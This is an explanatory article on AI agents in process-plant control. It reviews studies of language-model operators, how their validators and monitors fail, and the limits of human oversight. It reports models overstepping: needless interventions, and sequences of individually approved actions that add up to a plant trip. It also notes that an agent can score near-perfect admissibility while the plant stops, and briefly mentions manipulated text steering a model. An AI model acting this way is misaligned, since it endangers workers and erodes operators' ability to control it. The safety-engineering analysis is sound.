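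OperAItor also estimates financial losses, assuming that each stop costs $20,000. Without an agent, the 18 stops account for most of the $399,080 loss compared with a fault-free plant. The best combination, GPT-5 nano with T0 to T3 and few decisions, recovered $265,000. These savings mostly reflect the number of stops, so they add little independent evidence.

### A stronger model that didn't need its validator

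Alhazmi's benchmark has 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. In five scenarios, the basic control loops trip the plant. In another five, the loops are sufficient on their own, and the right decision is to do nothing. The remaining three require a change of product grade that the basic loops can't deliver.

Alhazmi's main configuration, Claude Sonnet 5 with a large allowance for reasoning, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. So did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost about 7 cents an episode compared with $2.32 for the main configuration, and a conventional controller that experts built for this plant. Claude Sonnet 5 with less reasoning kept the plant within its limits in 38 episodes, GLM-5.2 in 37, and basic control in 24.

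Alhazmi's validator checks each proposal against fixed limits and, for changes to setpoints or control functions, also simulates the next six hours. To find out how much the validator contributed, he repeated the 39 episodes with the main configuration, first without the simulation check and then without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original runs, the simulation check rejected nothing, and the fixed-limit check rejected only three proposals, all at a limit or just beyond it.

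This is good evidence that the model's success didn't depend on the validator filtering out many bad proposals. It is weaker evidence that other models could work without a validator. The validator rejected 27 of GLM-5.2's proposals for breaking fixed limits, nine times as many as it rejected from the first model, and Alhazmi didn't repeat the GLM-5.2 runs without it. Also, 39 episodes without a failure are too few to show much about rare failures. Even if all 39 were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

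The fixed rule table, which cuts production when pressure becomes critical and switches on protective functions when alarms persist, did as well as the main model at keeping within limits. The model was better at naming the cause, which it got right in 15 dangerous episodes, compared with 2 for the table. Both counts are generous, because an episode was scored as correct if any of several successive diagnoses was right. A site whose likely upsets all have ready-made remedies may therefore need only the rule table. Vyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their tutorial about cases where existing rules already cover the problem.

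The models also intervened too often. Across the four configurations, they acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, and the validator let these interventions through. Only one of the 42 episodes ended in a trip. But in a real plant, unnecessary interventions take up operators' attention and can complicate the next diagnosis, even when they don't cause a trip. Alhazmi's simulation check rejects an action if the predicted outcome is sufficiently worse than that of leaving the plant alone. A stricter validator could require a clear improvement, which would block many unnecessary actions and perhaps also some useful precautions.

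A validator checks only the actions a model proposes, so it can't correct a failure to act. In one scenario, the main model didn't respond to a change of product grade in any of three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target composition. The summary of the plant's state had listed the target and the measurement but not the gap between them. After Alhazmi added the gap, the model brought the composition to within 0.2 points of the target.

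### Why the two studies disagree about checking

The most obvious difference is the strength of the models. OperAItor used GPT-5 nano and three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while Alhazmi's test without a validator used a far more capable model with time to reason. OperAItor's results also suggest that model strength matters, since the weakest model gained the most from the gates.

The agents also had different actions available. Alhazmi's agent could switch on two protective functions that together make up the expert-built controller, so it didn't have to work out how far to move each setpoint. OperAItor's agents could start a spare pump, which is just as simple, but for other faults they had to choose combinations of setpoints and feed rates that affect several vessels at once.

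The scenarios also differed in whether a remedy was known to exist. Alhazmi included only dangerous episodes that the expert-built controller could survive, so every one had a known remedy. OperAItor's scenarios include broken equipment and several faults at once, and a few may have no remedy among the permitted actions. A validator could not improve the outcome in those cases.

Alhazmi's test also left other protections in place when the validator was switched off. The agent could still choose only from the short list of commands, and it could try an action in the simulator before proposing it. Access to the simulator probably explains why the simulation check never rejected anything, since the model could get the same kind of prediction beforehand. OperAItor's agents had no such tool, so when that study switched off the digital twin, the action was not simulated at all.

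A site with a strong model therefore has to decide where to put the simulator. Letting the agent consult it improves the proposals, but the agent may skip the step or misread the result. A separate validator runs the check every time. The agent and the validator can use the same simulator, but its errors then affect both, so the fixed limits and the trip still have to work without it.

All these results come from simulations or small laboratory rigs. OperAItor ran each combination of model, set-up and scenario only once, so differences of one or two stops could easily change in a repeat. Its simulated plant also paused while the agent and the validator worked, which favours slow checking methods.

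The evidence for ADMITBench isn't independent either. Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz, who wrote the OperAItor study, are two of ADMITBench's four authors, and the other two work for the company Refiant. Vyas and Mercangöz also took part in the earlier propose-and-validate studies and the tutorial. However, they published results that don't favour the gates, such as Qwen3's extra stop, and released their code and records. An outside group could use these to repeat the runs, ideally with a stronger model and a digital twin that doesn't match the plant exactly.

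## Where enforcement fails during live operation

A plant can trip even when the validator applies every rule correctly. The approved command may arrive too late, for instance, or the check may have used an incorrect reading.

### The answer comes too late

The shortest deadline in OperAItor follows the failure of the reflux pump, which returns condensed liquid to the top of the distillation column. Without this liquid, the column's trays run dry, and an interlock stops the plant 6.9 minutes after the pump fails. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to 2.0 minutes to confirm the same fault. A 2.0-minute delay would leave 4.9 minutes to choose an action, check it, start the spare pump and get liquid back onto the trays.

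Vyas and Mercangöz measured the average time per decision for each model and validator. Subtracting some of those averages from 294 seconds gives the time left for the spare pump to work:

| Model and validator | Average decision time | Time left before the trip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, no validation | 8 s | 286 s |
| GPT-5 nano, gates T0–T3 | 28 s | 266 s |
| GPT-5 nano, digital twin | 118 s | 176 s |
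| Llama 3.2 3B, gates T0–T4 | 191 s | 103 s |
| Qwen3 8B, gates T0–T4 | 398 s | 104 s too late |
| Mistral 7B, digital twin | 405 s | 111 s too late |

None of these delays affected OperAItor's results, because the simulated plant was paused while the agent and validator worked. With the T0–T3 gates, Llama 3.2 started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes of simulated time after the fault. Adding its average decision time of 90 seconds brings that to 4 minutes, still early enough. The slowest combinations would probably have missed the deadline in a plant that kept running. However, the averages cover all 20 scenarios, and a single failed pump may need less work than most. Faster hardware would also speed up the open models, which ran on a local graphics processor.

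Other faults leave more time. Without an agent, 18 scenarios end in a plant stop. Half of them reach it within 15 minutes of the first fault, and the other half take between 36 minutes and about three hours.

Alhazmi applied each accepted action after a fixed delay of 3 minutes, whatever the model's real response time. The delay hardly matters in one episode he describes, where the first alarm sounded at 2.9 hours and the plant would have tripped at about 6 hours. But after a reflux-pump failure, it would leave 1.9 minutes for the spare pump to work. His software also waited at least 15 minutes between calls to the model, so in a faster plant a second fault could cause a trip before the next call.

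Delay also makes the answer out of date. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) points out that a model's output is based on plant data that are as old as the time the model took to respond. If the example reactor is at 360 K and heating by 1 K a minute, a reply that takes 3 minutes is based on 360 K, but by then the reactor has reached 363 K. A feed cut that would have been enough at 360 K may now be too small.

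The time remaining is itself hard to estimate. OperAItor's monitor divides the distance to a limit by the current rate of change, which gives the reactor 8 minutes to get from 360 K to its operating limit of 368 K. But a reaction that releases heat speeds up as it warms. If the heating rate grows by 0.1 K a minute for every degree, from 1 K a minute at 360 K to 1.8 at 368 K, the time is only

(1 ÷ 0.1) × ln(1.8) = 5.9 minutes

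If a feed cut takes 2 minutes to slow the heating, the command has to go out within 3.9 minutes of the alarm.

The best remedy is a preset response that runs if no approved action has arrived by the deadline. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) uses a similar arrangement for simulated rescue work, where the agent starts a stored plan at once and corrects it as slower reasoning finishes. The reflux pump doesn't need a language model, because a fixed rule can start the spare as soon as the first pump stops.

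For slower decisions, the software can plan for the moment when the command will take effect. *Long-Term Memory for VLA-based Agents in Open-World Task Execution* (2026) describes a program for laboratory robots that predicts the state at the end of the delay, plans from that state, and discards steps whose time has already passed. Since the prediction can be wrong, the validator should read the instruments again just before it sends the command.

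Tests should also include the agent's delay. Zheng et al. advance their simulator by the time the agent took to respond, because a simulator that pauses during that time can make the agent look better than it is. OperAItor's software can also run with a moving clock, but Vyas and Mercangöz leave that test for later work.

### The reading or the model is wrong

OperAItor's biased pressure sensor, which reads 1.2 bar too low, would also cause a program that checks a coded rule to miss violations. Suppose the rule requires the pressure to stay below 3.8 bar. When the true pressure reaches 3.9 bar, the sensor reads 2.7 bar, so the program reports a margin of 1.1 bar even though the plant has already broken the rule.

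The interlocks in both studies avoid this error because they use the true state of the simulated plant, and Alhazmi's scenarios include no faulty sensors. Real trips depend on instruments that can also drift. Neither study therefore tests what happens if the trip's sensor and the AI system's sensor are wrong at the same time, for instance because the same technician miscalibrated both.

OperAItor's digital twin also started from the true pressure, whereas a twin in a real plant has to estimate it from the instruments. If that twin started from the false 2.7 bar, it would forecast 3.2 bar for an action that adds 0.5 bar and would probably approve the action. The real pressure would rise toward 4.4 bar and set off the interlock before reaching it.

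Comparing instruments with each other is the best defence. OperAItor's monitoring software confirmed the pressure-sensor fault within a minute, because the reading no longer fitted the other measurements. Working out which instrument or valve is at fault is harder, since a biased pressure sensor and a restricted vent have similar early symptoms. Until the cause is clear, a site can treat all the conflicting readings as suspect and restrict the AI system to advice, although some production will then be lost to false alarms.

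This comparison can't help if no instrument measures the quantity that matters. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes an accident at an Equilon site where the supervisor and operators assumed a drum's contents were cool because its bottom flange was cool. The contents were still hot, and six people died when petroleum vapour from the drum caught fire. An AI adviser that received only the flange temperature would have had no better evidence. A coded rule about a vessel's contents should therefore refer to an instrument that measures the contents.

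A simulator can also start from the right state and still make a wrong forecast. Alhazmi's simulator didn't receive the true disturbance, and its forecasts held the disturbance as last inferred from the measurements. It could therefore predict that an action was safe when that action later contributed to a trip, and Alhazmi reports that this happened in his longer failures.

Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the twin's forecast with the plant's actual state while a slow action is under way. For example, if the twin predicted that the reactor would be at 361 K five minutes after a feed cut, but it is at 364 K, the software should stop relying on the twin and call the operator. Because the action has already begun, this protects the plant only if someone can still stop or reverse it. A site with an imperfect twin should therefore start with small, reversible steps.

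Inputs can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. Manipulated text can steer a language model that reads plant documents, so nothing the model reads should be able to expand its authority.

### Permitted steps that add up to a trip

Three of the 156 episodes that Alhazmi ran with a language model and the full validator ended in a trip. In all three, the level went past its limit in the stripper, a vessel that removes dissolved gases from the liquid product.

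In one failure, the mix of reactants changed while the plant was running above its usual rate, and Claude Sonnet 5, set to low reasoning effort, wrongly blamed a sticking valve. It switched on the control function that cuts production near a limit and kept correcting setpoints, but the mix stayed wrong, and the stripper reached its high-level interlock 11.6 hours into the episode. At high effort, with the same disturbance and measurement noise, the model identified the right cause and switched on the function that corrects the mix. It also cut production in stages to keep the vessel levels within limits while the correction took effect. One pair of runs can't show how often more reasoning helps, and there might not be time for it in a faster plant.

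Another trip happened in a plant that needed no intervention. The feed composition was varying at random, but reactor pressure was normal and nothing was close to a limit. GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once, then switched on both control functions, cut production and moved setpoints. These changes upset the vessel levels, and the stripper drained to its low-level interlock at 16.5 hours.

In the remaining episode, GLM-5.2 correctly identified a change in feed composition and switched on the function that corrects it. It later changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which hadn't happened, and its setpoint corrections for that fault raised the stripper level to the high-level interlock.

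In both GLM-5.2 failures, the validator accepted each action individually, but the sequence of actions caused a trip. The six-hour simulation check rejects an action if it would cause a trip that waiting would avoid, or bring one forward by more than six minutes. It also rejects actions that use up too much of the pressure or temperature margin, but it has no such limit for vessel levels. This may partly explain why all three trips came from the stripper, since a level could move closer to its limit with every action as long as no single action led to a predicted trip.

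Comparing each action with doing nothing has another weakness, which is that the comparison starts afresh after every action. OperAItor's T4 gate, whose tolerance comes to 4 K for the invented reactor, does the same:

| Action | Peak forecast if the agent waits | Peak forecast with the action | T4 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 K | 358 K | Pass |
| 2 | 358 K | 362 K | Pass |
| 3 | 362 K | 366 K | Pass |
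| 4 | 366 K | 370 K | Rejected, because it reaches the trip |

Three approved actions have raised the expected peak by 12 K, although the site meant to tolerate only 4 K.

To prevent this, the validator can keep the forecast from the start of the upset and limit the total loss of margin since then. It would then reject action 2. But an old forecast becomes less reliable by the hour, and a worsening fault can use up the allowed loss, so that the validator blocks an action that would help. The site can also make the agent wait until its last action has had the predicted effect. Alhazmi's validator already had waiting times and a cap on the number of actions, and they didn't prevent these trips, so he proposes checking the whole course of the episode.

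A short forecast can miss slow damage elsewhere in the plant. In one OperAItor scenario, the reactor's vent gradually lost capacity. GPT-5 nano, running without validation, repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running through the fault but stopped at about 237 minutes, after the vent was working again, because the level in a distillation drum fell too low. The digital-twin set-up kept the plant running in this scenario, although its forecast covered only 30 minutes.

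### No permitted action helps

In four of OperAItor's 20 scenarios, the column's condenser loses most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz used a program to try the permitted actions one at a time from the moment the monitoring software confirmed the fault. It tried starting spare pumps, changing the feed rate, opening the gas vent, starting emergency cooling and changing the column's temperature setpoints. None of these actions kept the plant within its limits in those four scenarios.

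The physics explains why. The fault cuts the condenser's effectiveness to a fifth. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so even opening it fully gives only

(100 ÷ 60) × 0.2 = 0.33

or a third of normal cooling at the same temperatures. Vapour then arrives faster than the condenser can turn it into liquid. The pressure rises, and the drum that collects the liquid runs low. When the condenser is the only fault, the plant stops about 13 minutes later. A combination of actions might still save it, or extra equipment, but the analysis tested neither.

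The program escalated all four cases to a person, and ADMITBench's gates accepted the escalations. Its records averaged 0.998 for admissibility across the 20 scenarios. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly while the plant stops, so a buyer needs to see both the admissibility score and whether the plant kept running.

Refusing to act is also a decision, because the fault continues while the agent waits. After four rejected proposals, OperAItor's gates send no new command, which leads to a trip when the condenser has failed. A validator should therefore judge waiting by its predicted consequences, as it judges any other action. Misra and colleagues allow a plant profile to include unsafe-delay conditions in its consequence check. For the invented reactor, one such condition might prohibit "hold" above 364 K while the temperature is rising, unless the operator has taken over. The site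 also has to specify what happens next, as it does when a safety filter has no permitted command.

### Stopping the plant has its own hazards

An orderly shutdown is often the right choice when no other action passes, but it carries risk. A CSB digest cites an industry estimate that process-safety incidents are five times more frequent during start-up than in normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study that attributes half of refinery incidents to start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The first figure comes from loss data published in 1992, so the ratio may have changed. An unnecessary shutdown still exposes people to the risks of stopping and restarting.

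A plant can also be dangerous when it is shut down. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. Steam leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers. Monitoring software that ignores equipment marked "out of service" would miss the rising temperature.

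The safe way to stop also depends on the chemistry. In the invented reactor, cutting off the feed removes the source of heat. In OperAItor's reactor, the reaction absorbs heat and the feed helps to take it up, so the first high-pressure interlock stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running. An agent that learned "when in doubt, stop the feed" from the first plant could make matters worse in the second.

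Neither study measures these dangers. OperAItor counts a plant stop only as a financial loss. Alhazmi counts an orderly shutdown as a failure, the same as a trip, so a model can't improve his main score by shutting the plant down in good time. No model in his study chose an orderly shutdown.

Sites can reduce the need for full shutdowns by approving intermediate steps. Alhazmi's agent could cut production by 25% or 50% in stages, lower the pressure, or hold the plant at its lowest stable rate. A site can order these steps and set a limit at which the software moves to the next one. But a condenser with a third of its normal cooling might need production cut to about a third, which may be below the plant's lowest stable rate.

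### When two rules collide

Suppose the invented reactor also has a pressure limit of 9 bar and a relief valve that opens at 10 bar. An emissions permit allows the site to vent 100 kg of vapour in any hour. The cooling has weakened, the pressure is 8 bar and rising by 0.2 bar a minute, and the repair will take 30 minutes. Each kilogram vented lowers the pressure by 0.02 bar, so holding it steady takes 10 kg a minute. Cutting the feed to 70% halves the rise, and so halves the venting needed.

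| Response | Pressure reaches 9 bar after | Venting needed to stay there until the repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full feed | 5 minutes | 25 × 10 = 250 kg | 150 kg over the permit |
| Cut feed at once | 10 minutes | 20 × 5 = 100 kg | Both rules just met |
| Cut feed after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 25 × 5 = 125 kg | 25 kg over the permit |

The software can satisfy both rules if it acts immediately, but not if it waits five minutes. The validator should therefore search for an action that satisfies both before anyone decides which rule to break.

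If the feed valve jams, no such action exists. An AI system that puts the permit first would use up the 100 kg by minute 15. The pressure would then rise past 9 bar, and at minute 20 the relief valve would open and release an uncontrolled amount of vapour anyway.

The site could instead give the rules a fixed order of priority. Alhazmi's instructions to the model put process safety first, then equipment, keeping the plant running, product quality and money. A fixed order is fast and predictable, but this one doesn't mention the environment, so it isn't clear where an emissions permit belongs. Simply ranking pressure above the permit would also allow venting at 8 bar while the feed valve still works. And if the vapour is toxic and there are houses downwind, venting and not venting both threaten safety, so the order doesn't show which to choose.

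A pre-approved exception is more precise. The site might allow venting above the permit only when the pressure is at least 9 bar and the feed can't be cut any further, with a limit of 150 kg extra and an immediate call to the shift manager. The exception works quickly and limits the damage, but it covers only conflicts that someone foresaw. The company also can't exempt itself from a permit. It has to settle with the environmental regulator beforehand whether an emergency release is allowed, or accept that the release is a breach it may have to report.

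Escalation gives the decision to someone who can weigh facts the rules omit, such as wind direction. When the pressure will reach its limit in five minutes, escalation works only if that person answers quickly.

The pre-approved exception is the best choice for a conflict as foreseeable as this one. For less foreseeable conflicts, the software can escalate and apply the fixed order if nobody has answered within, say, two minutes. The protective system operates independently of the agent's rules. In OperAItor, the interlock fully opens the reactor's vents at 4.0 bar, so an emissions limit coded only into the AI system can't prevent that release.

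### Start-up, maintenance and bypassed interlocks

Many coded rules assume that the plant is already running. One of OperAItor's interlocks stops the feed, the heating and the steam when the drum below the condenser is nearly empty. This is sensible protection in normal operation, but at start-up the drum is empty and fills with condensed vapour only if the feed and steam are on. Operators of a real plant built this way would have to fill the drum from another source or bypass the interlock until the drum had filled.

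Monitoring software has the same problem. Vyas and Mercangöz fitted theirs to 3,040 samples from normal operation, including steady running at 70% and 85% of full production. A cold, half-filled plant resembles none of these samples, so the software would probably report a fault from the start.

People also have less information to rely on at start-up. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) lists inexact instructions, manual valves in the wrong position, new or modified equipment, and operators tired from long hours during the shutdown. After a hurricane in 2017, the CSB reminded companies that many automatic systems run under manual control during start-up. If an operator has put a control loop in manual, a new setpoint from the AI system may have no effect.

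Start-up accidents are infrequent but can be severe. Of 38 significant incidents that CSB (2005) had investigated since 1998, three occurred during the start-up of continuous equipment, and those three killed 22 people. Maintenance periods have similar risks. Safety+Health's *CSB video on refinery explosion highlights hazards of transient operations* describes a 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, during a scheduled maintenance shutdown.

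A site's hazard study may not cover these periods. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, found that start-up was by far the most common trigger in a set of losses, while hazard analysis often concentrates on steady running. A plant profile built from such a study will have the same gap, and the validator may approve a start-up action because nobody wrote a rule against it.

New control software is often installed just before a start-up, when the plant is least able to tolerate a mistake. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after a long outage to upgrade its control system and replace a vessel. A runaway reaction burst the vessel and killed two people. According to the CSB, the company hadn't tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart or adequately trained the operators on the new system. It would be safer to restart with the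 AI system switched off or limited to giving advice, and to extend its authority once the plant is steady.

The best general remedy is a separate set of rules and permissions for each operating mode. The AI system shouldn't choose the mode itself, because a failed pump and a planned stop can both cause low flow. If an operator sets the mode, the software can compare that choice with the measurements and apply the stricter rules when they don't match. In any mode that nobody has analysed, the AI system should only advise.

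Bypassed interlocks need the same care. Technicians may have to block a trip's output to test it, and some start-ups need a temporary bypass, like the one for the empty drum. The CSB says in its digest that nobody should bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting a start-up or shutdown. An approved bypass with a time limit and a substitute safeguard is different from one that somebody sets because the trip keeps stopping the plant.

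The invented reactor shows how short that time limit has to be. The company tolerates one rupture in a million years. Without the trip, the frequency is 0.0002 a year, so a bypass uses up the whole year's allowance in

0.000001 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.005 years, or about 44 hours

If cooling failures were five times as common during start-up, the allowance would last about 9 hours.

If the validator has no record of the bypass, it will keep approving actions as if the trip were in service. The plant profile should therefore read the state of every bypass directly from the safety system over a read-only link. While the 370 K trip is out of service, the software can withdraw the optimiser's permission to change the feed. It should restore that permission only after someone has tested the trip and put it back into service.

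## What the human operator can and cannot oversee

Many of the remedies for a failed check end with a call to the operator. To oversee an AI system, the operator has to notice that something needs attention, understand what the plant is doing, judge whether the proposed action is right, and override it if it isn't, all before the plant reaches a limit.

The invented reactor heats at a steady 1 K a minute, which gives the operator eight minutes between the alarm at 360 K and the operating limit. Suppose the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm and open the right display, three to work out what is wrong, two to judge the AI's proposal and one to enter a command to cut the feed. The cut then takes two minutes to slow the heating. The total is nine minutes, so the reactor passes its operating limit even though the operator made no mistake, and the easiest way to save two minutes is to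 accept the AI's proposal without judging it.

An override also has to stay in effect, which it doesn't if the optimiser raises the feed again a minute after the operator cuts it by hand. A site needs one switch that disconnects the AI and leaves the control loops at known setpoints, and operators need to practise using it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why the operator's job is harder than it looks. It describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

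Operators also get less practice when a process is automated. Someone who controls a process by hand every day knows how far to move a valve and how long to wait for the result. Bainbridge argued that these skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of the process, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who takes over after a long quiet spell also needs time to work out the plant's current state. People are bad at watching for rare faults, too. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people couldn't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening.

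She also argues that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more factors, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it. This applies closely to optimisers. An operator can see that 352 K is an acceptable temperature, but can't tell whether the last 60 setpoint changes were good.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in modern control rooms, where operators monitor for long periods and their actions suddenly become critical when the automation fails. Good automation also prevents upsets, so a plant with less of it would not necessarily be safer. If an AI system halves the number of upsets that reach the operator, the plant is worse off only if the operator's failure rate more than doubles, for example from one in ten to above one in five. A site could check for a decline that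 large by running regular simulator sessions with the AI switched off. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which people rarely have to correct, may need the most spending on training.

### Trusting the advice too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output over other evidence. It can make an operator follow wrong advice, such as to start the spare pump when the strainer is blocked, or ignore a rising temperature because it isn't in the assistant's output.

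Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants in criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Some participants received the support before making their own judgement and others afterwards. Incorrect support affected their judgements. This is indirect evidence for control rooms, where operators may face alarms and rising temperatures, but time pressure seems unlikely to make people more sceptical of an AI system.

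Expertise may not make people more likely to question an AI system either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) suggests that participants saw less need to question a language model because they considered it an efficient problem-solver, regardless of how much they knew about the field. Familiarity with AI was the only personal characteristic that had a statistically significant effect on any outcome. Managing a building's energy use is much less urgent than managing a reactor, but a site still shouldn't assume that a veteran operator will be a good critic of an AI system.

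Vendors often say that the user makes the final decision. In the British Safety Council's *High-stakes AI*, a scientist at the software company VelocityEHS says this about its safety assistant, but he also wants workplaces to reward people for questioning AI output instead of "rubber-stamping" it. One way to encourage questioning is to have the operator enter a diagnosis before the assistant shows its own. That would take perhaps 30 seconds, which the operator has in a slow upset but not always in a fast one.

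### How many messages an operator can handle

Even a careful operator can check only a limited number of things at once. ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a signal that requires no action from the operator shouldn't be an alarm. In a review called rationalisation, a team records each proposed alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available, and gives the alarm a priority.

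Under the standard's guideline, each operator should receive an average of about six alarms an hour, and about 12 is the most a person can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and floods should occur less than about 1% of the time. These are targets for judging an alarm system's performance, and a plant can meet the hourly average and still have a flood.

An AI assistant can use up this capacity quickly. Suppose an operator gets six alarms an hour, and the assistant warns of each one in advance but also gives one false warning for every correct one. The warnings add 12 messages an hour, for a total of 18 if the operator prevents none of the alarms. Even if every correct warning prevents its alarm, the operator still has 12 messages to deal with, twice as many as before.

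If the operator has to act on a prediction within minutes, it meets the definition of an alarm, even if the vendor says otherwise, and the site should put it through the same review as any other alarm. Predictions that can wait belong on a separate display that makes no sound.

### What happens to the credit for operator response

In a protection analysis, an operator's action can be treated as a possible cause of an accident, as an independent layer of protection, or as part of a safety instrumented function (*Integrate people into process safety*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026). An operator who approves bad AI advice could start an accident.

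Analysts generally count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer only if the alarm doesn't depend on whatever failed, the response is written down, and operators are trained to carry it out and have enough time to do so. The reactor's figure of one operator failure in ten no longer holds if the faulty instrument that causes an upset also feeds the AI adviser.

The size of the effect depends on how many upsets start this way. If s is the share of cooling upsets caused by a faulty instrument that also feeds the AI, and q is the operator's failure rate in all other upsets, the overall failure rate is

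P = s + (1 − s) × q

This assumes the worst, that the operator always believes the AI when the instrument is wrong. If the faulty instrument causes one upset in five, then

P = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

and the expected frequency of rupture rises from 1 to 2.8 per million years. Better advice in the other upsets doesn't solve the problem. If it cut the operator's failure rate there from 10% to 2%, P would still be about 0.22. The AI would improve on the original one in ten only if the shared instrument caused fewer than about 8% of upsets.

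The site can keep most of the credit by giving the operator a reading that neither the AI nor the control loop uses, such as one from a separate thermometer on the reactor, with its own alarm. The procedure should tell the operator to check this reading before accepting reassurance from the AI. Without such a reading, the analyst should give no credit for operator response in upsets that begin with a fault in the shared instrument.

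### Experiments in a simulated control room

The most relevant experiments come from Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, a European Union research and training project. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the EU research database CORDIS, describes the project's aim as merging human factors and AI with safety engineering, ethics and law. The researchers used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air.

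Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, and analysed the results of 87. The first group worked with ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps.

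Each participant faced three faults. In two, the pressure in a methanol tank fell because its nitrogen supply or the control of that supply had failed. In the third and hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off many alarms. Only a worker in the field could repair it, so the participant had to hold the temperature down until the 18th minute.

| Aid added | Two tank faults | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
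|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms in one fault, little other difference | Fewer failures and longer control of the temperature, but less accurate settings |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one fault, more consistent results in the other | No clear gain |
| AI adviser | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | No significant gain in performance |

The AI adviser clearly made people faster at handling the simpler faults, and in one of them the consequences were also less severe. It didn't significantly change the share of people who failed in any of the three scenarios. In the alarm flood, the only aid that significantly reduced failures was prioritising the alarms, which doesn't need AI. That result is only suggestive (p = 0.034), because the comparison involved 31 statistical tests and one or two would probably have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

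Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants with and without the adviser. Those with AI reacted faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the plant's recovery and the consequences were about the same in both groups, and overall performance was better without AI. Questionnaires also showed lower situational awareness (a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and what will happen next) in the AI group, although the abstract says that awareness rose. Within the AI group, people who followed the advice more closely scored higher on one measure of awareness. This may explain the abstract's claim, but it doesn't show that the adviser raised awareness.

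Eye tracking showed that participants who had the AI adviser looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures. Some followed the suggestions alone, while others compared them with the written procedure. One participant who relied on the procedure recovered more slowly and had more alarms than one who relied on the AI. Two people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the comparison illustrates the drawbacks of checking advice that turns out to be right.

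*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports physiological measurements from 41 participants during the same three faults. Participants with the adviser had smaller pupils (p = 0.0029), which usually indicates less mental effort. Differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating weren't significant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues count the lower effort as a benefit, and it probably is during a flood of alarms. It could also mean that participants were thinking less about the plant, which would fit the lower awareness scores.

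These papers come from one project and appear to share the data that Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) published, so they don't independently confirm each other. Their disagreement about overall performance may come partly from the analysis. Abbas and colleagues averaged each person's results over all the faults, which combines the gains in the simple faults with the lack of gains in the flood, while the 2025 comparison kept them separate. The benefit of decision support also depends on the task. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which decision support cut errors by 25% when 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for a nuclear plant fault. Advice can supply most of the answer when someone is picking a procedure, but not when they are holding a reactor steady while someone else repairs it.

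The experimenters didn't test whether people would catch bad advice in any of the three faults. They treated the AI's recommended settings as optimal, so following them was correct. The sessions lasted 15 to 18 minutes, too short to show whether people would lose skills or become bored over months of quiet running. The results are decent evidence that an adviser helps inexperienced people with simple faults, but they provide very little evidence about oversight.

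### Honeywell's products

Products have reached control rooms before that evidence. Honeywell piloted its advisory system, Experion Operations Assistant, at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The company reports that the system forecast five events in a heavy-oil unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm (Honeywell, 2025). Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), on the product's April release, gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. Chevron has also used Honeywell's AI-based alarm guidance to store experienced operators' knowledge before they leave, according to Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*.

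A few minutes' warning could be very valuable. For the invented reactor, where the nine-minute response is one minute too slow, five extra minutes would leave four to spare. But five correct forecasts are hard to judge without knowing how many others were wrong. Five correct warnings out of six would be excellent, but if only five in 500 were correct, operators would learn to ignore the assistant.

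Experion Cognition can also act on the operator's behalf. Honeywell (2026) introduced it in June after a live trial at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Honeywell says the system can widen each operator's responsibilities and let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. In a January announcement carried in *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility* (2026), Borouge claimed the potential for up to 20% more efficiency and 20% less downtime.

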